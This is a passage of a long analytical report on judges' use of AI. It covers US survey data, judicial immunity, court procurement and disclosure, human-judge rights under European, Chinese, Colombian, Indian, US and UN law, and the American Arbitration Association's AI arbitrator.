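| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 17.6% |
| Formally prohibited | 20.4% |
| No official policy | 24.1% |

The remaining judges had no staff. Two chambers with opposite labels for their AI policies might work in much the same way. One judge who "formally prohibited" AI lets clerks use it for research in the legal database Westlaw, while another who "permitted and encouraged" it forbids staff to let it write orders.

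Only 38.9% of the judges recalled the court administration offering them AI training, and about three-quarters of those judges attended. District judges, who run federal trials, were the least likely to attend (16.7%, compared with 40% of magistrate judges).

These figures have a margin of error of about nine percentage points, assuming that the judges who replied resemble those who didn't. They may not, since judges who use AI might be more eager to reply, or more reluctant to admit using it. The true share in the sample could be anywhere from 14%, if none of the 390 judges who didn't reply had used AI, to 91%, if all of them had. Neither extreme is likely, but the margin of error makes the figures look more precise than they are. Only six appeal judges replied, too few to draw conclusions about appeal courts.

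The answers also suggest that judges do not always know whether AI is used in their own chambers. Some did not know whether their clerks used it, and fifteen who had reported using particular AI tools also ticked "I don't use AI in my work". Herbert Dixon, a retired judge who helped write the US guidelines, told the ABA Journal that judges already use AI routinely to draft orders and opinions, which is hard to reconcile with the survey's two judges in 110. Practice may differ in the local Washington, D.C., court where Dixon served, or the surveyed judges may have under-reported their use.

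Some judges have let AI errors into their own rulings. Several judges who answered Jaitley and colleagues' questions mentioned recent, well-publicised cases of such errors, and one gave them as a reason to avoid AI. Another had heard of a colleague whose AI summary of a transcript included a witness who never testified. A third described a clerk who asked an AI tool for a legal memo out of curiosity and found that 10 of the 11 cases it cited were fake.

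A judge who discovers such an error can withdraw the ruling and issue a corrected one, but the parties may already have spent money acting on the first version. The judge suffers mainly embarrassment. One judge wrote that they would seriously consider resigning if they published an invented citation, though that would be a matter of conscience. A clerk in another judge's chambers can be fired for citing a hallucinated case.

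### Can a litigant sue the judge?

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada considered whether a judge can be sued for leaving a decision to AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer going through a divorce in a Nevada family court, had filed five motions. Judge Mari Parlade denied them all because they lacked a required heading, "Memorandum of Points and Authorities". Phillips said the heading was there, but not in capital letters. He concluded that software had searched for the capitals and that the judge had never looked at the motions, as Yona explains in *No Can Sue*.

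US judges have absolute immunity from civil claims over their judicial acts, even if they acted wrongly or maliciously. The exceptions are when the act was not judicial in nature or the judge clearly had no jurisdiction at all. Phillips claimed both, arguing that a ruling made "without any discretionary human thought" was not a judicial act, and that a judge who delegates the whole decision acts without jurisdiction.

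Judge Gloria Navarro rejected both arguments in *Phillips v. Parlade*. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the dispute concerned a case before Parlade, and nobody alleged that the events took place outside her chambers. Phillips had also cited no authority for his claim about jurisdiction. Navarro therefore held that Parlade was immune and dismissed the suit for good. Even if Parlade did rely entirely on AI, Phillips cannot sue her for it in federal court, as Volokh points out in Reason's *Judge's Allegedly "Relying Wholly" on AI in Order Is Covered by Judicial Immunity* (2026).

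Navarro did not decide whether Parlade had used AI, and nothing in the decision suggests that she had, according to Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made by AI*. Nor did Navarro hold that judges may let AI decide cases, or that such a ruling would survive an appeal. The suit was also a poor test case. The US District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) describes it as at least the tenth federal suit Phillips had filed over state court matters, none of them successful. Another court might give more thought to a claim with better evidence.

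A judge's immunity from lawsuits depends on the kind of act, not on how well the judge performed it. A federal appeals court held that a Michigan judge could be sued over a livestreamed mock hearing for a 15-year-old who had fallen asleep on a field trip, as Reason's *Michigan judge can be sued for livestreaming a mock hearing of teen* (2026) reports.

Judges are immune from lawsuits so that they can decide cases without fear of being sued by the losing party. That reason seems weaker if the judge did not decide anything. But a court could find that out only by investigating how the judge had worked, and then any losing party with a suspicion could demand an investigation, even if the suspicion rested on capital letters, as Phillips's did. It is probably better to keep judges immune and rely on appeal and disciplinary proceedings, the other remedies Volokh mentions.

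Judicial conduct bodies usually leave ordinary legal mistakes to the appeal courts, so they are unlikely to discipline a judge for a single wrong ruling. They would have more reason to act against a judge who signed 200 drafts unread, but proving it would require records of when each draft arrived and when the judge signed it.

### The court that buys the tool

In many places, judges began using AI before their courts had chosen any tools. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that the approved tools in the federal judiciary were "basically nil", and another was waiting for the results of a pilot. Yet 38.4% of the judges had used Westlaw's AI research tools and 28.6% had used ChatGPT. Banning AI without providing a safe tool may only lead people to use an unsafe one.

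One judge asked for a tool that does not share information and never makes up cases. The court can write the ban on sharing information into the contract, but it has to test whether the tool makes things up. It could run the tool on closed cases similar to those the court handles and have lawyers check the results. But a small test can be misleading. If the tool invents something in one case out of 100, it has a 37% chance of getting through 100 test cases without an error. The court would need about 300 test cases without an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

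The test results also apply only to the version that the court tested. Suppliers update their models, and an update that improves research might make summaries worse. The contract should require the supplier to notify the court of changes, so that the court can repeat the test, and to give an independent auditor access to the tool. A court has more power here than a defendant like Loomis, who can do little about a secret formula, because the court can refuse to buy the tool.

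The court should keep a record of each prompt, the tool's answer and the judge's changes to that answer. The record would contain confidential material, and judges may reasonably worry that it exposes their private thinking. The court could seal it and open it only for an audit, an appeal or a disciplinary complaint.

### Should judges have to disclose their use of AI?

Disclosing that software summarised the evidence would let the homeowner check whether the summary included her best photograph. Otherwise, she may assume that the judge saw the photograph and gave it little weight. In the California pilot described earlier, litigants will not know whether the judge's assistant is reviewing their case.

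A court's software may make the same mistake in hundreds of cases, and litigants cannot look for a pattern if they do not know which cases to compare. Judges can reply that they do not disclose which paragraphs a law clerk drafted, and that they are responsible for the ruling either way. One judge in the survey, speaking of lawyers as well as staff, cared only whether the result was correct, not whether it came from AI or another source. The comparison with clerks is fair with regard to responsibility, but a clerk works for only one judge.

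A duty to disclose every use would be hard to apply. Search engines now put AI answers above their results, and word processors suggest the next phrase. One surveyed judge doesn't use AI but has a spouse who does and who shares the findings. If every ruling carried the sentence "the court may have used AI", litigants would soon ignore it. Disclosure could also give the losing side another reason to contest correct rulings, or lead cautious judges to avoid a tool that would have helped them.

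A narrower duty to disclose would avoid most of these problems. Judges would disclose AI use when the software summarised evidence, recommended a result or drafted the reasons, and would name the tool and the task. They would not have to mention spelling corrections or a search for cases that they then read themselves. Ideally, they would tell the parties before ruling and show them any summary of the evidence, because a missing photograph is much easier to add then than on appeal. Judges would still have to check the software's work, since a judge can disclose AI use and still sign a draft without reading it.

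### Appeals when nobody knows about the tool

An appeal can correct some AI errors even if neither side suspects that the judge used AI. A lawyer who looks up a fake citation will find that the case doesn't exist, and a litigant can recount the days in a miscounted deadline. The appeal court asks whether the ruling is wrong, so the losing side does not have to prove what caused the mistake.

Errors in handling the evidence are harder to see. If a summary leaves out the photograph, the judge may find only that the tiles were "slightly uneven", and an appeal court will rarely reconsider that finding. If anchoring on a draft raised the award, the ruling contains no visible error, because a judge could have reached the same figure without software.

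Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 of 1,000 AI-assisted rulings are wrong. The losing side notices the error in 20 of them, can afford to appeal in 10 and wins 8 appeals. The other 42 errors stand. If disclosure doubled the number of errors people noticed, and the other proportions stayed the same, appeals would correct 16 errors and leave 34. Disclosure only helps people notice errors. It does not make appeals cheaper or make higher courts more willing to re-examine the facts.

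An appeal also corrects only one ruling. If a tool has misapplied the same consumer-protection rule in 300 cases, an appeal court that doesn't know about the tool will treat the one appeal it hears as an isolated mistake. With a record of which rulings the tool helped to draft, the lower court could find the other 299 and tell the parties. To correct those rulings after the time for appeal had run out, it would need the power to reopen judgments, which courts normally have only in narrow circumstances.

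## The right to a human judge in law

Suppose the homeowner with the uneven tiles learns that software decided she must pay the builder €4,200. If she objects that a person should have made the decision, she is claiming a right to a *human decision*. If she accepts a first decision by software, provided a person reconsiders the case when she asks, she is claiming a right to *human review*. If she mainly wants to know how the software affected the result, she is claiming a right to an *explanation*. A legal system can grant any of these rights without the others. For example, the robot judge that Estonia was rumoured to be building would have given litigants human review but not a human decision.

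The main human rights treaties do not explicitly require judges to be human, because their drafters had no reason to consider an alternative. Lawyers therefore argue about whether the wording implies such a requirement.

### Can a machine be a tribunal?

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds 46 countries, covers criminal charges and disputes over civil rights and obligations, such as the builder's claim. It gives the people involved the right to a fair, public and reasonably prompt hearing before an "independent and impartial tribunal established by law".

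"Established by law" is the easiest part to apply. In a case against Iceland summarised in legalblog.ie's *Independent Courts [ECHR]*, the European Court of Human Rights found a violation because of irregularities in the appointment of one judge, who had helped decide an appeal over road traffic offences. If one irregular appointment breaches the requirement, a machine judging without statutory authority would surely breach it too, though a parliament could pass a statute granting that authority.

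Independence is more contested. Some scholars argue that software can never be independent of the people who programmed it and chose its training data. *Why a Human Court?* replies that independence means freedom from interference, not from influence, since judges are also influenced by their education, their databases and their prejudices. A court would lose its independence if the government could adjust its software before a political trial, just as it would if the government could threaten its judge. The essay adds that experts can inspect the data behind a machine's ruling but not a judge's mind. This advantage is smaller with LLMs, whose developers often keep the training data secret.

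Sir Geoffrey Vos, who heads the civil courts of England and Wales, takes the opposite view in *Keynote speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2025), though he says he can see both sides. He grants that upbringing shapes people much as training shapes machines, but thinks we understand "independent and impartial" as describing humans, including the differences their upbringing produces. In his view, machines can imitate independence but cannot feel empathy or show mercy. That is an odd reason to deny that machines are impartial, since sympathy often makes people doubt a judge's impartiality. His better reason is that people can challenge a government's or a company's automated decision in court, but cannot challenge a final judgment any further.

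Both sides can find support in the European Court's case law on what counts as a "tribunal". The court usually defines a tribunal by its function, as a body that decides disputes by applying legal rules after a set procedure, and a machine could fit that definition. In the Icelandic case, however, the court also held that a tribunal must consist of judges chosen for their technical competence and moral integrity. Software might well be competent, but it is hard to say what moral integrity would mean for it.

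*Why a Human Court?* argues that the main difficulty lies in the word "fair". The European Court requires a tribunal to "hear" the parties by properly examining their arguments and evidence. The essay doubts that AI can follow changing social attitudes, weigh evidence that fits no pattern known in advance, or recognize when courts should step in because the other branches of government have stopped working. It makes an exception for simple orders to pay undisputed invoices. The essay was written when the EU AI Act was still a draft, and its first two doubts concern the technology of that time. Current LLMs handle unfamiliar facts much better. The third doubt is partly about who has the authority to challenge a government, which better software would not resolve.

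Other lawyers want to amend the text. *Prawo do bycia sądzonym przez człowieka* ("The right to be judged by a human") argues that Article 6 and the matching article of the UN's civil rights covenant already implicitly require a human judge and should do so explicitly. An amendment would settle the matter, which remains open for now. Vos (April 2026) still called it a "massively difficult question" in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*.

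Vos also suggests that if a machine cannot be a tribunal, Article 6 may be breached every time machine learning informs a ruling, and might need softening. This seems to go too far, because a judge who reads an AI summary is still the tribunal, just as a judge who reads a clerk's memo is. The difficulty begins when the judge does little more than sign the ruling.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to "a decision based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An order to pay €4,200 has legal effects, so the right could apply to a robot judge's ruling, although the GDPR does not mention robot judges. Only individuals have this right, so two companies arguing about a delivery date could not use it.

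Article 22 lets an organisation automate a decision in three cases: if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if the person has explicitly consented, or if EU or national law authorises it and protects the person's rights. In the first two cases, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. In the third, the legislature chooses the safeguards, so Estonia could pass a law allowing software to issue payment orders, perhaps with a judge available to any debtor who objects. A right to human review usually remains even when an exception applies.

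Article 22 covers decisions that are "solely" automated. Under guidelines from European data protection authorities, a court could not avoid the article by having somebody click "approve", because human involvement counts only if the person considers the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. SCHUFA argued that it made no decisions because it only calculated scores, and banks decided whether to lend. The court held that producing a score was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, a machine's draft judgment might count as an automated decision if the judge relies on it heavily. But the Court of Justice was worried that nobody could hold the agency to account if only the bank's step counted as a decision. That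 gap does not arise when a court runs its own software, so the comparison may not hold.

The GDPR also supports a right to an explanation. People subject to an automated decision can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. In February 2025 the Court of Justice held that this means an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied, so a formula alone is not enough. The homeowner might learn, for instance, that the software gave no weight to undated photographs.

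She may struggle to enforce any of this against a court. To protect judicial independence, the GDPR bars data protection authorities from supervising courts' judicial work, so she would probably have to raise the point on appeal. Criminal courts mostly fall under a separate EU directive, which has a similar rule and a similar exception for decisions that a law authorises.

France has a stricter rule for some rulings. Article 47 of its 1978 data protection act bars courts from basing a decision that involves assessing someone's behaviour on automated processing intended to evaluate aspects of that person's personality. The rule does not include the word "solely", so a French judge who gave real weight to a score like the one in *Loomis* would probably break it, even after considering other evidence. The rule would not stop software from counting the days since an invoice or measuring a ridge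 between two tiles, because neither task evaluates anyone's personality.

### Court software under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act does not ban robot judges. Its statement that final decision-making must remain human is in a recital, part of the explanatory introduction, which guides interpretation but creates no duties of its own. The Act's *Annex III*, which is binding, lists as high-risk any AI that courts use to "assist a judicial authority" in researching and interpreting facts and law, or in applying the law to the facts, along with similar tools for arbitration and mediation. Vos notes that these words may cover only systems that advise judges. On that reading, the Act would regulate advisory systems more strictly than systems that decide cases, though Vos would be surprised if systems that decide cases were not covered.

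Some tools that fit the description are exempt because they do only minor work. The exemption covers tools that perform narrow procedural or preparatory tasks, improve work a person has finished, or check for deviations from earlier decisions. The table gives examples from the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes*.

| Status | What the software does |
|---|---|
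| High-risk | Groups similar cases, finds the reasoning used before and suggests text for the ruling; recommends whether a claim is admissible |
| Exempt | Sorts new claims by type; polishes the style of a finished judgment; points out factual questions that a judge's draft has not addressed |
| Not covered | Assigns cases to judges by workload; builds a timeline from the evidence; removes names from judgments |

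The Commission assesses a system as a whole, so a supplier can't escape the high-risk rules by dividing a drafting tool into harmless-looking modules. But some of the lines it draws are optimistic. Satterthwaite (2025) warns in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* that a tool that rewrites a judgment for clarity may change its legal meaning. A timeline that leaves out the text message in which the homeowner first complained could also mislead the judge as badly as an incomplete summary. The Commission's guidelines, published in May 2026 as *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, are neither final nor binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the Commission acknowledges in *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026).

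Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, if they think the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

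The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, an amending regulation took effect, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It delayed the duties for court tools until 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. European courts therefore have no duty under Article 14 yet. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter but depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little effect before then either. Tools that public authorities already use may have longer to comply. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law*, written before the amendment, describes a transition lasting until 2030.

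Public bodies will also have to assess how a high-risk system affects fundamental rights before they use it. *Commission rights method flags AI credit scoring and insurance pricing* (Rijo, 2026) describes a method the Commission has given to EU-funded AI researchers. The method rates the likelihood and severity of harm to each right on a four-level scale and does not average across rights. If courts used a similar method, they could not treat a faster hearing as compensation for a less fair one.

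### China's rule and China's practice

China has the firmest rule. Article 5 of the Supreme People's Court's *Opinions on Regulating and Strengthening the Applications of Artificial Intelligence* (2022) forbids AI to make decisions in place of a judge. In the Chinese text, the ban holds however advanced the technology becomes. AI output may serve only as a reference, the judge remains responsible, and users may decline the software's help. The court's president, Zhang Jun, repeated in March 2026 that AI must remain "assistive" and that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

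The document is court policy, and the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice notes that China has no dedicated legislation on AI in criminal proceedings. The policy limits AI to an assisting role but encourages extensive use of it, including tools that draft judgments and tools that warn when a ruling deviates from the usual standard. Five months before the policy appeared, Chen, in *China's court AI reaches every corner of justice system*, reported a court official's account of software that had a role in every verdict and altered "perceived human errors". Satterthwaite says that Chinese courts use AI to monitor and evaluate judges' decisions, which gives judges a reason to conform. A judge's right to decline the software may mean little, because the judge's superiors use the warnings.

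Shenzhen's courts are one example of AI assisting judges. *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* (Zheng, 2026) reports that, according to the courts, judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 more than the year before. If a judge spends 2,000 hours a year on cases, the time available for each has fallen from about four hours to two hours and 40 minutes. Much of the saving may come from less typing. Newsgd, a provincial news site, reports that preparing a document used to take an hour and now takes under five minutes. The figures come from the court that built the system and don't measure how closely judges read the drafts.

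Liu and Li (2025), in *How do judges use large language models?*, found that judges in Shenzhen first make a provisional decision, then have a model draft the reasons for it, and then revise the draft. This keeps the choice of winner with the judge and avoids anchoring on a machine's suggestion. But judges often discover while writing out their reasons that their first impression was wrong, and generative AI, as Schlegel warned, tends to produce arguments for the conclusion it is given. Liu and Li suspect that the process reinforces judges' existing beliefs, though their experiment with real judges gave mixed results.

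Shenzhen has since added rules for *agents*, AI systems that plan and carry out a series of steps by themselves. The rules, described in the Shenzhen Institute of Big Data's *Application Guidelines for "Agent Technology" in the Judicial Field*, forbid courts to delegate adjudication or approval to an agent. They also forbid anyone to disable the audit trail. This second ban could matter more, because the trail might show whether the judge had opened the draft.

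### Colombia, India and the United States

Colombia's Constitutional Court has ruled on a judge's use of a chatbot. In 2023, a judge in Cartagena had to decide whether a health insurer could charge fees for an autistic boy's treatment. The judge asked ChatGPT about the law and included its answers in the ruling, which went in the boy's favour. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court considered whether this violated due process, including the right to be heard by the judge the law designates. It found no violation, because the judge had made the decision and given reasons for it before consulting the chatbot. But it held that AI must not replace human reasoning in judging, required judges to be open about using it, and ordered the judiciary's governing council to write guidelines. The council did so in partnership with UNESCO, according to the Victorian Law Reform Commission's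 *International guidelines for court users, judicial officers and court staff*.

The order of events is a sensible test, but it is hard to apply because only the judge knows when they made up their mind. Shenzhen's method would pass if timing were the only criterion.

In India, high courts supervise the lower courts in their states and can set rules for them. The Kerala High Court's policy of July 2025 bars district judges from using AI to reach any finding, order or judgment. They may use approved tools for tasks such as translation, but a person must check the result and the court must keep a record of each use. Judges and staff who break the policy risk disciplinary action. The ban goes further than most European rules, since a judge could breach it by using AI to draft a finding, even after checking the draft carefully.

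The US Constitution forbids the government to take life, liberty or property without due process of law, and the Supreme Court does not appear to have decided whether a machine could provide it. Its older cases could support either answer. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts decide how much procedure is due by weighing the person's interest, the risk of error and the value of extra safeguards, and the burden on the government. This test favours accurate, cheap software, especially if human review would correct few errors. The same year, in *North v. Russell*, the court let Kentucky try minor criminal charges before judges with no legal training, because a convicted defendant could get a new trial before a judge who was a lawyer. A state might defend the use of a machine in traffic cases in the same way.

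*Morgan v. United States* (1936), however, is an obstacle to robot judges. The case concerned a federal official who set prices for livestock traders. The Supreme Court held that "the one who decides must hear", meaning that the official had to consider the evidence personally, although assistants could sift it first. Article III of the Constitution is a further obstacle in federal courts, because it gives federal judicial power to judges who hold office "during good Behaviour" and receive a salary. Only a strained reading would include software. State courts, which decide most American cases, are not subject to Article III.

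### The United Nations and UNESCO

Satterthwaite, the UN's Special Rapporteur on the independence of judges and lawyers, argues most clearly for a human judge. In her 2025 report, she writes that the right to an independent and impartial tribunal "requires access to a human judge". The UN's Human Rights Committee regards that right as absolute, so on her reading no backlog could justify an exception. She applies the requirement to small claims too, since a few hundred euros can matter a lot to a poor litigant.

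The report does little to derive this reading from the treaty. It relies mainly on the views of judges whom Satterthwaite consulted, who mentioned the dignity of defendants, the sensitivity of family cases and the inability of AI to reason. The word "access" is also ambiguous. Judges agreed that AI must never make the final decision, which suggests a right to a human decision, but a litigant who can take a machine's ruling to a human judge also has access to one. Satterthwaite also writes that small claimants should not be "required" to give up human adjudication, which leaves open whether they may choose to.

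Some of her recommendations would change existing practice. She says predictive analytics should never be a basis for detention, a rule that would exclude many American uses of risk scores. She also says judges rather than ministries should decide which tools courts adopt.

In December 2025, the UN agency UNESCO published guidelines for courts with fifteen principles, including transparency, accountability and human oversight, according to Daily Sun's *UNESCO outlines ethical rules for AI use in courts* (2025). An earlier draft, UNESCO's *Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals* (2024), justified the guidelines by citing a survey in which 44% of people working in justice systems had used AI tools for work but only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines or offered training. Neither document is binding, but courts can adopt such guidance as their own rules. According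 to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*, Paraguay's Supreme Court has approved a policy in line with UNESCO's guidelines that limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when it influences a case.

| Instrument | Binding? | What it forbids | What it allows | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 6, European Convention | Yes | Unfair hearings; tribunals without a legal basis | Assistance; a machine tribunal is disputed | National courts, then the European Court of Human Rights |
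| Article 22, GDPR | Yes | Solely automated decisions with legal or similar effects on individuals | Such decisions under one of three exceptions | Mainly courts themselves |
| EU AI Act | Yes, but court duties start in December 2027 | High-risk tools that people cannot effectively oversee | Assistance, including full drafts | National authorities, which may not interfere with judging |
| Article 47, French data act | Yes | Basing rulings about behaviour on automated personality assessments | Tools that do not assess personality | French courts |
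| China's 2022 opinion | Court policy | AI deciding in place of a judge | Drafts, similar cases, deviation warnings | The court hierarchy |
| Colombia's T-323 | Yes | AI replacing a judge's reasoning | Disclosed, checked support | Colombian courts |
| Kerala's 2025 policy | Yes, for the state's district courts | AI reaching findings, orders or judgments | Approved tools with human checks | The High Court |
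| US due process | Yes | Unfair procedures | Unsettled for machine decisions | US courts |
| UN report | No | Replacing human judges; detention based on predictions | Assistance that judges have chosen | Nobody |
| UNESCO guidelines | No | Use without human oversight | AI that supports judges | Nobody, unless a court adopts them |

### A judge who signs every draft unread

A judge could sign 40 machine drafts each morning without opening one, and each judgment would still bear the name of a properly appointed human. Vos raises this possibility when he asks whether judges should be allowed "simply to endorse the AI's advice", and he expects that checking the advice in every case will be slow and expensive.

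The judge breaks most of the binding rules as they are written. Under the GDPR, signing without considering the case is a token gesture, so the decision is solely automated and unlawful unless an exception applies. In Colombia, the judge fails the timing test because the machine's reasoning came first and no human reasoning followed. Under China's policy, the software has decided in place of a judge. In the United States, the person who decided the case did not hear it.

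Article 6 also rules out letting software decide a case in the judge's place, whether or not a machine can be a tribunal. If a machine cannot be one, no tribunal heard the case. Even if it can, the software was not a tribunal "established by law", because the law gave the power to decide to the judge. A parliament that wants machine tribunals has to create them openly through legislation.

The EU AI Act fits the case less well. The developer may have met Article 14's requirements by providing warnings, explanations and a button for rejecting the draft. The judge could have overseen the system but chose not to. The court might be at fault for assigning oversight to someone with no time for it, but the Act sets no minimum time for reading a draft.

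The homeowner's main difficulty is proof. When the *Morgan* dispute returned to the Supreme Court in 1941, the justices said that lawyers should not have questioned the official about how he had reached his decision, just as they could not question a judge. So an American litigant has some authority for a right to a decision-maker who considers the evidence, but very little means of finding out whether she got one. Courts elsewhere also keep judges' deliberations secret. An audit trail would help only if the litigant or an appeal court could see it.

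She may not always need that proof. The European Court of Human Rights can find a hearing unfair because the judgment did not address a decisive argument, whatever the cause. If the unread draft left out her photographs of the tiles, she could win on that ground without knowing that the court used software. But this protection depends on the software making visible mistakes. A better model would mention the photographs and give a plausible reason for rejecting them, and nothing in the judgment would show that no person had looked at them.

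## Which cases, if any, could be left to a machine

A parliament that created a machine tribunal would have to decide which cases to send to it. Lawyers, judges and legislators have given answers ranging from none to every routine claim.

### Four positions

The strictest position keeps AI out of the decision, even as an aid. Kerala's High Court takes this view for the district judges it supervises. California has moved towards it for arbitrators, private decision-makers whose rulings the parties agree to accept. The state's governor signed *Senate Bill No. 574* on 30 September 2026. An earlier version, quoted in Daily Journal's *AI in ADR*, forbade arbitrators to delegate "any part of their decision-making process" to generative AI. The bill still banned delegating decisions as it neared enactment, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances*.

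In the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), legislative staff justified the bill by citing a steady stream of cases in which lawyers and judges carelessly relied on wrong AI output. A better reason for a ban is that it also protects careful people, since judges cannot anchor on a machine's draft they never see. But a strict ban might also rule out useful tools like the Default Assistant.

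Most official policies allow AI to assist judges but not to replace them. Lord Sumption, a retired justice of the UK Supreme Court, defended this position in a June 2026 *Daily Telegraph* article, summarised in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*. He considers AI invaluable for working through vast quantities of material, as in complex fraud cases, but thinks it cannot empathise with people's "aspirations, their failings and their follies". He regards a judge's impressions and emotional responses as a proper part of judging. Judges must therefore check AI material for moral sensitivity as well as accuracy, and courts must be open about using it. He also predicts that people will be less willing to accept losing a case if a machine, rather than a person, decided it.

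That prediction has some experimental support, although the gap in perceived fairness narrowed when the parties got a hearing. The argument for emotional response is harder to accept without limits, given how much the defendant's character swayed the judges in the war crimes experiment.

Vos would go further than Sumption and let the parties agree to a machine's decision, with human judges as the last resort. A fourth position would make the machine the normal first step in routine cases, whether or not the parties agreed, and let anyone dissatisfied go to a human judge. D'Amato's 1977 plan worked roughly this way for preliminary questions, and so did the system Estonia was rumoured to be building. The main advantage of this fourth position over Vos's proposal is that a party who benefits from delay cannot block the machine's use.

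### Vos's argument from cost

Vos believes that routine decisions will move to machines for economic reasons, whatever lawyers think of the idea. He expects programs to decide many routine cases as reliably as judges do. At first, courts would use them only with the parties' agreement, but he predicts that parties will soon agree automatically because the programs are so much faster and cheaper.

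The number of claims is also likely to grow. Vos (2026), in *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, puts the number of disputes in England and Wales at some 15 million a year. The cost of lawyers used to keep many of these out of court, but a chatbot can now turn a pile of documents into an arguable claim at no cost. Courts cannot give every claim the same attention, and Vos thinks most people will accept a rougher solution for a dispute about £50 than for one about millions.

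Vos's favourite example is the online marketplace eBay, which claims to resolve 60 million disputes a year. He doubts that humans decide them and infers that users are content with this. But a buyer with a broken kettle has few other cheap ways to get a refund, so using eBay's process doesn't show that people would choose it over a judge.

Vos also doubts that assistance would save enough, given the time that checking takes, and that is why he looks beyond it. Sumption expects ministers to be disappointed by how little AI speeds up the courts, and he may well be right if judges check AI material as thoroughly as he wants. The Pakistani experiment suggests larger savings, though nobody measured how well the judges checked the output.

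### Why courts differ from arbitration

Vos (2026), in *AI in Arbitration*, distinguishes courts from arbitration. He explains that people who choose arbitration can already agree on the procedure and on which country's law applies, so they can also agree to let a machine decide. People in court have not agreed to this. Vos describes the right to a human decision as deeply entrenched in the UK's constitutional settlement, so changing it would take legislation. He also has doubts about Article 6. Developers would also have to build models for particular kinds of dispute and test them for reliability and bias.

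Vos argues that people should give up a human decision only "with their eyes open", because nobody can challenge a final judgment any further. He would require their fully informed consent and a change in the law by parliament after careful debate. *UK judge says AI will decide cases* (Sinha, 2026) reports that he repeated the consent condition in Sydney in August 2026.

He expects humans to keep the final appeals about basic rights and the development of legal principles. People will also have to help litigants come to terms with the results, since the loser may need months to accept a decision a machine can make in seconds.

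Vos's prediction partly conflicts with his safeguard. If agreeing to a machine becomes automatic, many people will agree without thinking, as they do with phone contracts. In his February speech, Vos allowed an exception to the right to a human decision for people who have accepted another method in advance. Read broadly, that would include a homeowner whose builder put a clause sending disputes to a machine on page nine of the contract. A rule that counts consent only if it is given after the dispute has arisen, when both sides know what they might lose, would fit his standard better. He leaves other questions open, including whether people could agree to a machine in criminal cases and whether every case should keep a final appeal to a human.

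### Compensation for injuries

A group of French academics from Le Club des Juristes has recommended considering algorithmic systems, including AI, for compensation cases such as personal injury, where the sums are much larger than £50. Vos cites the recommendation with approval and reports the group's view that setting the amount is largely mechanical once a machine has access to every relevant recent award.

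Consistency is a strong reason for the proposal, because two people with the same injury should not get very different sums from different judges. Much of the work is also arithmetic, such as adding up lost wages and medical bills, but deciding which numbers to use is often difficult. If a 40-year-old roofer hurts his back, doctors may disagree about whether he will ever work on a roof again, and the answer could change the award by hundreds of thousands of euros. A machine that follows past awards would also repeat any mistake in them, such as awarding too little for chronic pain.

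A court could have a judge decide the disputed medical questions and leave the calculation to software. Parties who agree on the medical facts could go straight to the calculation.

### A working example: the AI arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers private disputes, offers the closest thing to Vos's proposal now in use. It opened its "AI arbitrator" to construction disputes in November 2025, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The cases have two parties and no live witnesses. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a case goes through these steps:

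1. The claimant files the claim and pays $2,500. The other side has 10 business days to agree to the process. If it refuses, the claimant gets the money back, and the case goes to ordinary arbitration if the parties had already agreed to use the AAA.
2. The claimant submits arguments and evidence, the other side answers, and the claimant may reply. Each has 10 business days.
3. The AI summarises the claims, evidence and law, and the parties comment on the summaries.
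4. The AI drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. A human arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

The AI also picks the human arbitrator from the AAA's list, and a party can object, for example because of bias. The parties may agree at the start to make the award advisory.

Letting the parties correct the summaries is better than a court using AI without telling anyone. However, according to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, the parties see neither the AI's analysis of the key issues nor its draft award. They also promise not to call the arbitrator as a witness in later court proceedings. A losing party would therefore find it very hard to learn whether the arbitrator rewrote the draft or signed it after a glance. The law firm Travers Smith suggests that parties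 would want to know, for each case, whether the human confirmed or overturned the AI's decision. The association could at least publish overall figures on how often arbitrators do each without breaching confidentiality.

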